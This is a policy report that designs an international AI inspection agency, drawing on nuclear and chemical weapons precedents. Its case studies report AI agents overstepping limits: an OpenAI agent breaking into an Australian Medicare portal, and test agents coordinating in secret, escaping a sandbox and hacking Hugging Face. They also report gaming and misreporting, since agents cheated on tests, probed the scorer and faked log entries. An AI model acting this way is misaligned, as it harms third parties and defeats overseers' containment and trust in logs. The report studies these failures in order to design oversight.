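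The World Bank's board created the Inspection Panel in 1993 to hear complaints from groups of two or more people who say the bank has harmed them by breaking its own rules. After an early case, the bank withdrew from the Arun III dam in Nepal. In 2000 the panel criticised a plan to resettle farmers on traditionally Tibetan land in China, and China gave up the bank's money and said it would pay for the project itself. The panel can change what the bank does, but it has no power over a government that doesn't need the bank's money.

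The Aarhus Convention gives people in Europe and Central Asia rights to environmental information and justice. Any member of the public can file a complaint against a state with its committee of independent experts, but the committee's findings have full authority only if the convention's parties endorse them. In 2017 the European Union, which is a party, refused to accept a finding that it gave campaigners too little access to its courts. The parties postponed the decision for four years, and the EU amended its law just before they met again. In 2021 the parties agreed to suspend some of Belarus's rights under the convention after the government shut down an environmental group. Belarus left the convention the next year.

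The agency needs to accept complaints about its own work and about governments that fail to enforce the treaty. If a model attacked a hospital, a resident of that city should be able to ask why inspectors missed a warning and why the developer's government failed to enforce the treaty. The body that handles complaints should decide for itself whether to investigate. The World Bank's board had to authorise each investigation by the bank's Inspection Panel, and it turned down or narrowed several early requests.

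Non-voting seats for outside groups seem safer than voting ones. Each country sends two government delegates, one employer and one worker to the annual conference of the International Labour Organization (ILO), and all four vote independently. The arrangement has lasted since 1919, but a group with votes can also stop the work. In 2012, because of a dispute over the right to strike, the employers refused to agree on which countries the conference's standards committee should examine, and the committee examined none. It's also unclear who would fill the equivalent of the worker's seat in an AI agency. Companies could easily pick a delegate, but the people exposed to AI risks have no union to pick one for them.

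*Assemblies.* The Council of Europe's assembly consists of members of national parliaments. In 2006 its investigator Dick Marty, who had no power to summon witnesses, used flight records to show that 14 European states had colluded in secret CIA detentions and transfers. A similar assembly for AI could do such work cheaply if the agency had to answer its questions. The Global Assembly gathered 100 people, chosen largely by lottery, before the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow, but negotiators had no duty to respond to it. A citizens' assembly for the agency might meet every two years to consider one political question, such as how much risk to accept from a new model. The agency's council would have to reply in writing within 90 days.

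The agency should have a whistleblower channel. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, and has paid out more than $2 billion since Congress created the programme in 2010. The agency couldn't offer such rewards unless it collected fines, but the lottery for inspection visits would help it protect informants. The agency's own staff need a separate way to report to someone outside the Director-General's control.

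The IMF's evaluation office reports to the fund's board, not its management. The office's 2011 report attributed the fund's failure to warn of the financial crisis partly to groupthink. When the office later examined the euro crisis, it couldn't get some sensitive documents or establish who had made certain decisions. An AI agency should therefore be required to keep records and hand them over to its evaluation office. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes a broader, multilateral review of how major decisions on global AI governance are made, along with supervisory rights for affected parties.

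### What nuclear and chemical inspectors keep secret

The IAEA's standard agreement with members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the agency to publish or pass on what it learns through inspections, with limited exceptions. The agency may give specific information to its board and to staff who need it, and may publish summaries of a country's nuclear material if the board decides to and the countries concerned agree. Each year the public gets a short statement of general conclusions, while governments get a longer report on how inspections went.

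The rule has protected industrial secrets fairly well, but it hasn't kept contested findings secret. The agency's reports on Iran go to the board as restricted documents, and journalists often have them within hours. Whoever leaks a report can choose when to release it and which passages to stress. An AI agency would do better to publish its own version on a fixed date.

The OPCW sorts confidential information into three levels, from "restricted" to "highly protected", and has a commission that settles disputes over breaches. After the 2018 poisonings in Salisbury, it published a summary that confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent without revealing how to make it. The chemical's name and structure appeared only in the full report, which went to member states.

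Secrecy also affects inspectors who disagree with their employer. In 2019, leaked documents showed that some OPCW staff disputed the official report on a chemical attack at Douma in Syria. The organisation's inquiry found that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality, and Russia has used the dispute to discredit the report. The AI agency should let any inspector attach a signed dissent to a finding, so that inspectors have a lawful way to record disagreement.

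### A schedule for publication

The schedule below is an illustration, with assumed times.

| When | What the arm releases |
|---|---|
| Within 3 days | New standards without their secret test material, council votes, missed declaration deadlines, and warnings that outsiders need to protect themselves |
| Within 60 days of a visit | The public version of the finding, the host's reply and any dissent |
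| When the victim has fixed the flaw, or after 90 days | The registry's entry on a security incident |
| Every year | Declared chips and training runs by country, and the number of visits, complaints and redactions |
| After 10 years | Full inspection reports, minus anything still dangerous |
| Never | Model weights, informants' names, private personal data and instructions for building weapons |

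The head of the arm would decide on companies' requests for redactions. Three outside reviewers with security clearance would hear appeals. They could remove a technical detail, but not the fact that inspectors had found a violation. The council could delay publication of each finding only once, by 30 days, if a majority explained why in writing.

Here is how one finding might look in both forms. The case is invented, including the company and the country.

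| | Full report to the council | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Hall 3 of Company Y's data centre in Country X, with a floor plan | Company Y's data centre in Country X |
| Finding | One job used 12,000 chips for 19 days, or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and nobody reported it | The company didn't report a training run above the limit of 10^25 FLOP |
| Evidence | Job logs, power readings by the minute, and an interview with a technician | Computer records and power readings |
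| Model | Its design, training data and the fingerprint of its weights | An unreleased general-purpose model |
| Not established | Whether someone copied the weights, because six days of network logs are missing | Whether copies exist elsewhere, because some network logs are missing |
| Reply | A named manager thought that further training of an old model didn't count; his emails are attached | The company says it misread the rule |
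| Next step | Evaluators test the model on site, using a listed set of secret tests | The agency will test the model and publish whether it crossed a threshold |

The public version omits the interview because Company Y could probably work out which technician had spoken. It keeps the reference to the missing logs, which the company would most like to remove, because readers would otherwise think the matter was closed.

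### The Medicare portal and the missing 84 days

On 18 June 2026, US time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password. The agent read parts of internal program files and created a small test file.

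The damage was small. OpenAI said the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but it had found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. However, the company did not tell the government until 10 September, 84 days later, or 83 if both dates are Australian, as they are for the intervals below.

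| Interval | Length | Effect of a 72-hour reporting deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in on 19 June to OpenAI's internal record, by 12 August | Up to 54 days | None |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email on 10 September | At least 29 days | At least 26 days shorter |
| Email to the first time anyone at Services Australia looked at it | About 36 hours | None |
| First look to the Prime Minister's office | About 8 days | None |
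| Prime Minister's office to the public announcement on 24 September | About 5 days | None |

A deadline starting from the internal record would have brought the warning forward to 15 August at the latest. The earlier warning would have mattered because anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles would also have known about the break-in when he met Sam Altman in early September, a week before the formal notification. Even 72 hours may be too long for a flaw that outsiders can exploit. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

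The deadline would not have shortened the longest delay. OpenAI found the break-in only because it went back through its records after the Hugging Face incident in July. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that the company's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, said the review covered 50 petabytes of data. If the clock starts when a company knows about an incident, the company has a reason not to look. Starting it at the break-in would be no better, because OpenAI would have missed the deadline before it knew about the break-in. The agency would need to separately require companies to monitor their agents and keep the logs, backed by the standards division's rules on detection time.

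The rule also needs to specify when the reporting deadline starts. Lehane said that OpenAI contacts those affected once it is "confident" it has identified an incident, but he did not commit to a deadline. If the deadline ran from that point, the company would control when it started. He also noted, fairly, that some governments want a thorough analysis while others want to know immediately. The rule would satisfy both if it required a brief alert within 72 hours of the first internal record and a full account within 30 days.

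A reporting deadline for OpenAI wouldn't have fixed the delays in Canberra. The company emailed an address for public tip-offs at 2.42 a.m., and staff found the message in a daily sweep the next afternoon. The IAEA keeps a list of national contacts who can receive a nuclear warning at any hour, and an AI agency could do the same. No reporting rule would have stopped the agent or secured an old portal. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems hadn't noticed the breach.

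OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the break-in and for the company's response. OpenAI and Anthropic have told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a reporting law, and acknowledged that reporting is at their own discretion for now, according to Okaz's *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي*. The government plans a regulator with power to penalise companies that don't report "rapidly". Companies that report in time should get some protection, but the government hasn't said how long they will have. The recommendation is only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) points out.

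Parliament did more than the government to tell the public what had happened. After a request from Senator Fatima Payman, a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and texts in November, which provided the detailed timeline. Parliament had less power over the company. Australia called on Altman to attend an inquiry, but OpenAI offered its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, instead, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*. The company told the inquiry that its first responses "fell short" (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026)). An international assembly would probably have the same difficulty getting the executives it called to attend unless members made attendance compulsory under their own laws.

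### When the agency abuses its power

The agency would know where the world's AI chips are, which companies use them and what the best models can do. Much of this information would be valuable to a spy or a competitor. *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence* (Bullock, 2025) considers a far more powerful body, a Global AGI Agency that would be the main controller of a single AGI, with support from the UN, an engineers' association, governments and companies. Mechanisms for democratic accountability and access are one of its four core elements, but Bullock lists the limits of that accountability and the centralisation of power among ten challenges.

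Member states can vote to restrict an inspection agency, and they can refuse to admit its staff. If the agency also ran the world's only AGI, a vote would have little effect unless someone else could switch the system off. The treaty should therefore forbid the agency from building frontier models or selling access to them.

An inspection agency can still grow beyond its purpose. In 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let it name those responsible for chemical attacks. Russia called this an abuse of the Convention, though supporters could answer that most voting members had openly chosen the new power. It is more worrying when an agency's powers grow without a vote. A register of large cloud customers, for instance, could gradually become a way to watch researchers or dissidents. The treaty should limit each set of data to a stated use and require a two-thirds vote of the conference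 to add another use.

Governments can misuse honest inspections as well. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, and the Security Council replaced the inspection commission later that year. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and Iran accused the IAEA of paving the way for the attack and suspended cooperation with it within weeks. The AI agency could state what inspectors hadn't established as prominently as what they had, and refuse to let any government see a draft before the others. Softening its findings wouldn't prevent such misuse and would make them useless.

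Bayer, in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, worries about capture by powerful states and leading companies. She wants public audit results, rotating seats and rights of appeal. States would keep a veto over foundational standards but not over technical enforcement. The limit on enforcement vetoes is a good rule, since a government shouldn't be able to cancel an inspection result it dislikes. Extending the veto over standards to thresholds would be a mistake, because one country could keep an outdated limit in place for years.

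In this design, the council could overrule the agency's proposed response to a finding but couldn't change the finding itself. A company or state that disputed the facts could appeal to a small tribunal of judges and technical experts, which could order a correction or compensation for a leak. The conference could dissolve the agency by a vote of three quarters of all members, so no single state could force or block its dissolution. The treaty should also require a dissolved agency to return members' declarations and destroy its secret tests in front of outside observers, because anyone who obtained its archive could use it as a guide to the world's data centres.

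## How the four parts would handle one case together

The agency could mishandle a case even if each of the four parts did its own work well, because most cases depend on one part passing something to another in time. The table below is an illustrative design based on the duties already described. Its rows show what each part sends and its columns what each part receives.

| From / to | Standards division | Compute office | Inspectorate | Accountability arm |
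|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standards division** | – | Scores that show smaller models catching up, so the office can lower its reporting limit | Tests, harness settings and containment rules | Draft standards, and answers to public comments |
| **Compute office** | Early notice of large training runs | – | Declarations, gaps in the ledger and suspicious orders | Yearly totals and missed deadlines |
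| **Inspectorate** | Tests that failed, or that models recognised as tests | Physical counts and corrected serial numbers | – | Findings, hosts' replies and signed dissents |
| **Accountability arm** | Patterns in the incident registry | Tips about undeclared sites | Incident alerts, tips and reviews of closed cases | – |

The agency should share some information only with people who need it. The accountability arm would remove an informant's name before passing on a tip, and secret test material would go only to the evaluators who run the test.

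### Keeping the judgments apart

The people who write a standard shouldn't certify that anyone complies with it. They are slow to admit that a test they wrote is bad, and if they know which company is about to fail, they could be tempted to adjust the threshold. Inspectors who didn't help draft the standard will also find its unclear clauses. Similarly, ISO writes standards but leaves certification to other organisations. However, inspectors must ask the standards division what an unclear clause means, and if the division has five working days to reply, one answer could take longer than a four-day visit. The agency would also need two groups of people who can test frontier models, and there are hardly enough such people for one.

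Compute data can trigger an inspection but shouldn't decide its result. In the ledger example, most of the missing chips were in repair or in transit, which the ledger couldn't show. An analyst who raises an alarm also has a reason to want it confirmed. But a ten-day review, 48 hours' notice and a four-day visit take more than two weeks in total. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP before the inspectors arrived, though not one of 10^26 FLOP.

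The accountability arm should review inspectors' work but not direct it. If it chose the sites, it would later be judging its own choices, and anyone who could organise a loud campaign could influence which sites were inspected. Similarly, the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes and can criticise the aviation regulator, but can't give it orders. The drawback of this separation is that someone who rightly suspects inspectors of ignoring a site may wait months for a review while they continue to ignore it. The agency could at least require inspectors to answer every tip in writing within 14 days.

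### Safety, promotion and safeguards at the IAEA

The IAEA divides its work among departments. One writes nuclear safety standards and sends expert teams to countries that invite them. The safeguards department carries out inspections that states have agreed in advance to accept. Others promote nuclear power and science or run aid projects. Their legal powers differ too, since safety experts have no right of entry and most safety standards are only advice.

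All of these departments answer to the same Director General and board, however, and their aims can conflict. In November 2008, the board approved a study to help Syria plan a nuclear power station, days after inspectors had reported uranium particles at a Syrian site that Israel had bombed. Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, argued that Syria was entitled to help because nobody had proved anything against it. He may have been right, but it looked odd for one organisation to investigate and assist Syria at the same time. The United States had dealt with a similar conflict in 1974 by splitting its Atomic Energy Commission into a regulator and a research agency. The AI agency would avoid most of the problem by leaving access to models and chips to a separate body.

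The IAEA separates data from inspection less strictly than this design does. Its satellite analysts and inspectors belong to the same department and evaluate each state together. This saves time and lets inspectors correct analysts' mistakes immediately. The AI agency could hold joint meetings too, as long as only the inspectors sign the finding.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, with safeguards reduced so that the scores would reflect their full ability. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline. OpenAI's technical report describes how some of them left messages for one another on an internal server, then used that server to get onto the internet. From there they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

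METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI (2026) said in its first public account that the models had been after the test's solutions. Five weeks later, METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Most already had the right answer by cheating but believed the scorer would reject it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the scorer would have accepted it, so the attack did not improve their scores.

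| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the message board. They decide that the test needn't stop. |
| 5 July | The server has failed, and staff discover that agents had gained control of it. They take it offline and rebuild it. |
| 7 July | The tests resume. |
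| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start shutting the test down. |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports. |

### Before the attack

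Suppose the agency had existed since early 2026, with the containment rules and reporting deadlines from the earlier sections in force. This assumption is generous, because scientists did not call for international containment standards until October.

The standards division's strictest containment level would probably have prevented the attack, because the agents would have had a copy of the software library inside a sealed environment, with no shared server to escape through. The division could also have insisted on better test questions. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A good standard would require evidence that every task has a solution and would let a model report that it was stuck. But the specimen standard on network intrusion also requires removing a model's refusals, so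 the agency would have ordered tests under conditions much like OpenAI's.

The compute office would have helped less. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release drove most of the attack. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so its training almost certainly exceeded the office's reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The office would have registered it and alerted the standards division, whereas a rule that applied only at release would have missed it. But agents were already leaving each other messages on 12 May, during training, before there was a finished model to test. Chip counts and power readings wouldn't have shown that agents were attacking another company.

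A resident inspector with access to OpenAI's incident log would have had the best chance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several signals. Under the 72-hour reporting rule, the agency would have heard about them on these dates:

| OpenAI's first record | Alert due | Time left before the attack |
|---|---|---|
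| About 26 May | 29 May | 43 days |
| 27 June | 30 June | 11 days |
| 5 July | 8 July | 3 days |

These dates make the agency look more effective than it would be, since people report only what they recognise as important. The staff who let the test continue on 27 June would probably have decided that there was nothing to report. One team had seen the message board in May, but the leaders who handled the 5 July failure either didn't know about it or didn't grasp its significance. The reporting rule would have to list events that staff must report even if they think them unimportant, such as any agent reaching the internet from an environment that should be offline.

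An inspector might have misread the signals too. The restart on 7 July was the easiest point to intervene, because OpenAI already knew that agents had gained control of a server. If OpenAI had needed an inspector's agreement to resume, someone outside the company would have had to ask what the agents had been doing on the server.

### During the attack

The agency could not have helped once the attack began. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on a single machine to having administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's systems. Inspectors who gave 48 hours' notice on 11 July would have arrived on 13 July, as the attack was ending. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without outside help.

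Only automatic monitoring could have been fast enough. OpenAI says its current system for reading models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company has improved its monitoring with hindsight, so the claim may be overstated.

An alert also does little good unless someone stops the run. On 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests. California sued OpenAI in November, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes an allegation that OpenAI detected a later escape, on 20 September, within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours. No court has tested the claim. The containment standard's 15-minute limit for stopping a model could help in such cases only if it covered every serious alert as well as the planted decoys.

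### After the attack

The agency might have helped identify the attacker a few days sooner. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that by 16 July the company had informed law enforcement but didn't know whose model was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The accountability arm's registry could have sent Hugging Face's technical evidence to every frontier developer on 16 July and required each to search its records. By 20 July, that evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. If Hugging Face had found the name earlier, OpenAI might have linked the attack to its own tests on 17 July and stopped them before agents took over one of its research clusters on 19 July.

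From 20 July onwards, the agency would have been no faster. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public a day later, well within 72 hours. If inspectors had given notice on 21 July, arrived on 23 July and stayed for four days, their final report would have been due on 25 August, one day before METR's. The public version might not have appeared until 24 September.

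The inspectors could have asked questions that METR couldn't. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, which didn't cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went or whether the planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI also chose the dates the review covered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives them as 7 to 13 July, while METR says its scope started on 26 June but nearly all its data came from 7 July or later. Both accounts put the May warnings outside the review.

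METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They could ask for data but couldn't take it directly from the company's systems, and they couldn't query the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI could redact anything non-public beyond the general terms of the work. METR stands by its conclusions but admits that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some judgment calls during drafting and redaction. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called for a neutral investigator with "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". The inspectorate would have close to that level of access and independence, and it wouldn't need a company's invitation.

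It would also need its own AI tools. METR had about 1,300 transcripts to analyse, many of them millions of tokens long, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol. That model was one of the two involved in the attack, and METR often found it unreliable. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own servers. Inspectors should also compare a developer's logs with the victim's wherever they can, because METR estimates that agents had faked some entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although all the cases it found were small.

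Efforts to preserve the evidence began later than they needed to. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reported that a group of Republican state attorneys general warned OpenAI in early August to keep its records. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August, 39 days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Under the agency's rules, the duty to preserve logs would have begun on 21 July with the notice of inspection.

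The accountability arm would have been most useful in putting this attack in context. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but had publicly reported only 27 incidents by mid-November. If that is right, the public could have learned from a compulsory registry roughly how common these failures were, even if some entries had to wait for repairs. The arm would also have to examine the agency's own conduct. If a resident inspector had been at OpenAI since May and noticed nothing, the arm should publish the reasons.

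### Reviewing a flag before a challenge inspection

OpenAI's staff dismissed a real warning in June. The compute office would more often have the opposite problem, because real violations are likely to be rare. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that it monitors 200 sites and that two are in violation. It has a signal, perhaps based on power use, that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of the other sites. The expected numbers are:

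- true flags: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8
- false flags: 198 × 0.05 = 9.9
- share of flags that are true: 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 9.9) = 15%

So the office would get about 12 flags, about ten of them for innocent sites. If each led to a challenge inspection, the agency would publicly accuse ten innocent hosts of cheating to catch two guilty ones. If it repeated the exercise every quarter and the errors were independent, it would wrongly flag nearly one honest site in five within a year, and few governments would put up with that for long.

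A review stage would remove most of these errors. An analyst and an inspector, neither of whom helped raise the flag, would have ten days to look for a second source of evidence, such as the operator's chip purchases, or for an innocent reason for the power use. The table assumes that they keep 90% of the true flags.

| | True flags | False flags | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal alone | 1.8 | 9.9 | 15% |
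| After a review that keeps 10% of false flags | 1.6 | 1.0 | 62% |
| After a review that keeps 50% of false flags | 1.6 | 5.0 | 25% |

The last row shows what could happen if the second source has the same weaknesses as the original signal. A factory that looks like a data centre on a power meter may also look like one in a thermal image, so reviewers should look for a different kind of evidence. Even a good review reduces the share of violations caught from 90% to 81%.

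The reviewers could close a case, add the site to the next round of ordinary visits, or recommend a challenge inspection. In most doubtful cases they would choose an ordinary visit, which carries no accusation. If someone seemed to be moving chips out of a building, the Director-General could skip the review. Member states would keep their right to request a challenge inspection at any time.

Closed flags should stay on file. If a second flag concerned the same site within, say, 90 days, different reviewers would reopen the first one. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June and 5 July concerned the same server, and under a rule like this, the people handling the July alert would have seen the June one.

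### Who settles disagreements

After the attack, OpenAI said it would clarify who decides whether to pause an activity, isolate a system, notify those affected or approve a restart. The agency should settle the same questions for itself before its first case. The rules below are illustrative.

| Disagreement | Who decides | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| An inspector thinks a standard is out of date | The Director-General, within three days | The written standard applies |
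| Staff disagree about whether an agency test is safe to continue | Either the test's leader or the lead inspector can stop it; restarting takes both | The test stays off |
| The compute office won't reveal a source to inspectors | The Director-General, after seeing the source | Inspectors may make an ordinary visit |
| Publishing a fact might help attackers | The head of the accountability arm, with an appeal to the cleared outside reviewers | A short warning goes out without the detail |
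| The arm and the inspectorate disagree about an inspector's conduct | The arm decides what its review says | The arm publishes the inspectorate's reply beside it |

An outdated standard is probably the hardest of these cases. In May, agents set up their first message board using login details that OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company at first saw the July attack mainly as a security issue and only later as a case of models pursuing their goals by unacceptable means. A containment standard limited to security breaches might not have applied to agents leaving each other notes, even if the notes worried an inspector.

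But if inspectors could fail a company on instinct, the company would never know what the rules were, and governments would suspect bias. So the inspector should report that the company met the standard, add a signed warning, and send the case to the Director-General, who could tighten the rule for 30 days. The standards division needs about 20 weeks to replace the rule, so a majority of the council would have to extend the temporary change until then.

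The state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI stop testing its models' hacking skills until it could show that it had the tests under control, but the specimen standard relies on such tests. The developer should have to treat an untested model as over the threshold and keep it under the strictest containment, so that a long pause doesn't become a loophole.

When publication conflicts with security, the Director-General shouldn't have the final word, because the Director-General is responsible for the inspectors and might call an embarrassing fact dangerous. In July, the agents used previously unknown flaws in software that other companies might also have been running. Those companies needed a warning at once, but a full description would have shown attackers how to exploit the flaws. The arm could name the software and advise its users to disconnect it, then publish the details on the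 registry's usual schedule. Because even the short warning would give attackers a hint, the inspectorate could appeal against it, and the outside reviewers should decide within 24 hours.

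## What the agency can do when a member breaks the rules

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' attack the same day it realized they were responsible. A government that had secretly trained a model above an agreed limit would be more likely to deny it, and the agency would then have to persuade other governments to respond.

### Finding a breach, declaring it and making it costly

Three things have to happen before a government that breaks the rules is penalized. Inspectors have to establish the facts. The governing council has to decide whether those facts amount to non-compliance, which is partly a political judgement because the council must decide, for example, whether an unreported training run was a clerical error or deliberate. And other states have to penalize the offender, for example by refusing to sell it chips.

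Agencies usually establish the facts themselves, leave a council of member states to declare a violation, and have little control over the penalty. Only states have customs officers, export licences and armies, and they don't like promising in advance to punish an ally. The division also protects inspectors, because governments would put far more pressure on them if their findings led straight to sanctions.

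*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security arrangements: the IAEA, the OPCW, the START nuclear arms treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and sensitive technology. It points out that the IAEA can't itself act against a state. The IAEA reports to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions that each UN member then has to carry out at home. At every stage, a state under suspicion may find another state to protect it.

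The agency doesn't have to prove the most serious violation to censure a member. According to the text the IAEA circulated, its board found in 1993 that North Korea had broken its safeguards agreement and that the IAEA couldn't verify that nuclear material had stayed out of weapons. An AI treaty should let the agency formally find that it can't verify compliance. Otherwise, a government could escape censure by keeping inspectors away from the evidence.

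### North Korea, Iran and Syria

Inspections in North Korea began in May 1992, and inspectors soon noticed that the country's declared plutonium didn't match its nuclear waste. After North Korea refused a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, the board declared it in non-compliance on 1 April 1993. According to the United Nations, the Security Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to call on North Korea to comply. The Council imposed no penalty.

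In May 1994 North Korea hurriedly unloaded its reactor, so inspectors could no longer work out the fuel's history. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* says that the board suspended non-medical aid on 10 June and that North Korea left the organisation three days later. A deal with the United States kept the main nuclear site frozen under inspection from late 1994 until North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002. The Security Council imposed sanctions in October 2006, five days after the country's first reported nuclear test.

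An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors then uncovered almost two decades of undeclared activity. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. Russia and China voted for the referral, which passed by 27 to 3, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*. AFP's chronology dates the first UN sanctions to 23 December 2006. After years of sanctions and talks, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and close monitoring in 2015. Iran was complying when the United States left that deal in 2018, but gradually stopped afterward.

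A second case is still open. On 12 June 2025 the board found that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material (News, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Irans uranium stocks*, 2026). Israel attacked Iran the next day, the United States later joined in, and Iran suspended cooperation. The board didn't report Iran to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, by a vote of 23 to 3, with Russia and China against this time. The Arms Control Association (2026) considered action by the Security Council unlikely.

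The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, appealed to the Security Council in October for immediate access but did not get it (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Murphy reported on 19 November that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter (*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, remained unaccounted for.

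In April 2020 OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the village of Latamenah in March 2017. The OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and facilities. Syria didn't, and in April 2021 the conference of member states took away its votes in the conference and the council. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Newsday reported that no member had received this penalty before.

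The penalty doesn't seem to have changed President Bashar al-Assad's behaviour. Rebels overthrew him in December 2024, and the new government began to reveal stockpiles he had hidden. The OPCW's council restored Syria's votes by consensus in July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances", as DW reported. By then the organisation had been publishing monthly reports on Syria's chemical weapons for more than 12 years, and the April 2026 report was the 151st (OPCW (2026)).

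| Case | First suspicion | Formal finding | UN sanctions or loss of votes | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Mid-1992 | April 1993 | October 2006 | About 14 years |
| Iran, first case | August 2002 | September 2005 | December 2006 | 52 months |
| Syria, Latamenah attacks | March 2017 | April 2020 | April 2021 | 49 months |
| Iran, second case | 2019 | June 2025 | None from the 2026 referral by 19 November | About seven years so far |

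### Acting before a training run ends

A training run at 2026 scale takes about 100 days. A developer could have finished three in a row in the time the IAEA took to reach its finding on North Korea, the quickest in the table, and eleven before the first finding on Iran. Slow responses make some sense for nuclear weapons, because enrichment plants take years to build and sanctions can interrupt the work, but sanctions can't recover a copy of a finished model.

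This agency would be much faster, but perhaps not fast enough. Under the procedures described earlier, reviewing a flag takes ten days, and an inspection takes about 35 days from notice to final report. If the council then voted within 14 days, the process would take up to about 59 days. At that pace, a 100-day run would still be under way at the vote only if the compute office had flagged it in the first 41 days.

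The treaty therefore needs a way to stop the run while inspectors work. Scholefield and colleagues propose letting an international network of AI safety institutes pause development if the risks are unacceptable. In this design, the Director-General could order a pause when a review upheld a serious flag, and the host government would have to enforce it. Even with a good review, more than a third of the flags in the earlier example were false. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, leaving 116,000 chips idle for 49 days would cost about $410 million. Most companies could use the chips for other work during a pause, such as serving customers, but the agency's tribunal should be able to award compensation if the pause was a mistake.

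### The ladder of responses

The table sets out five responses in rough order of severity. The procedures and most of the times are illustrative.

| Response | Who must act | How quickly | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction period | The Director-General sets a deadline; the host fixes the problem | 30 days for bookkeeping errors, 14 for a suspect training run, which stays paused | Nobody |
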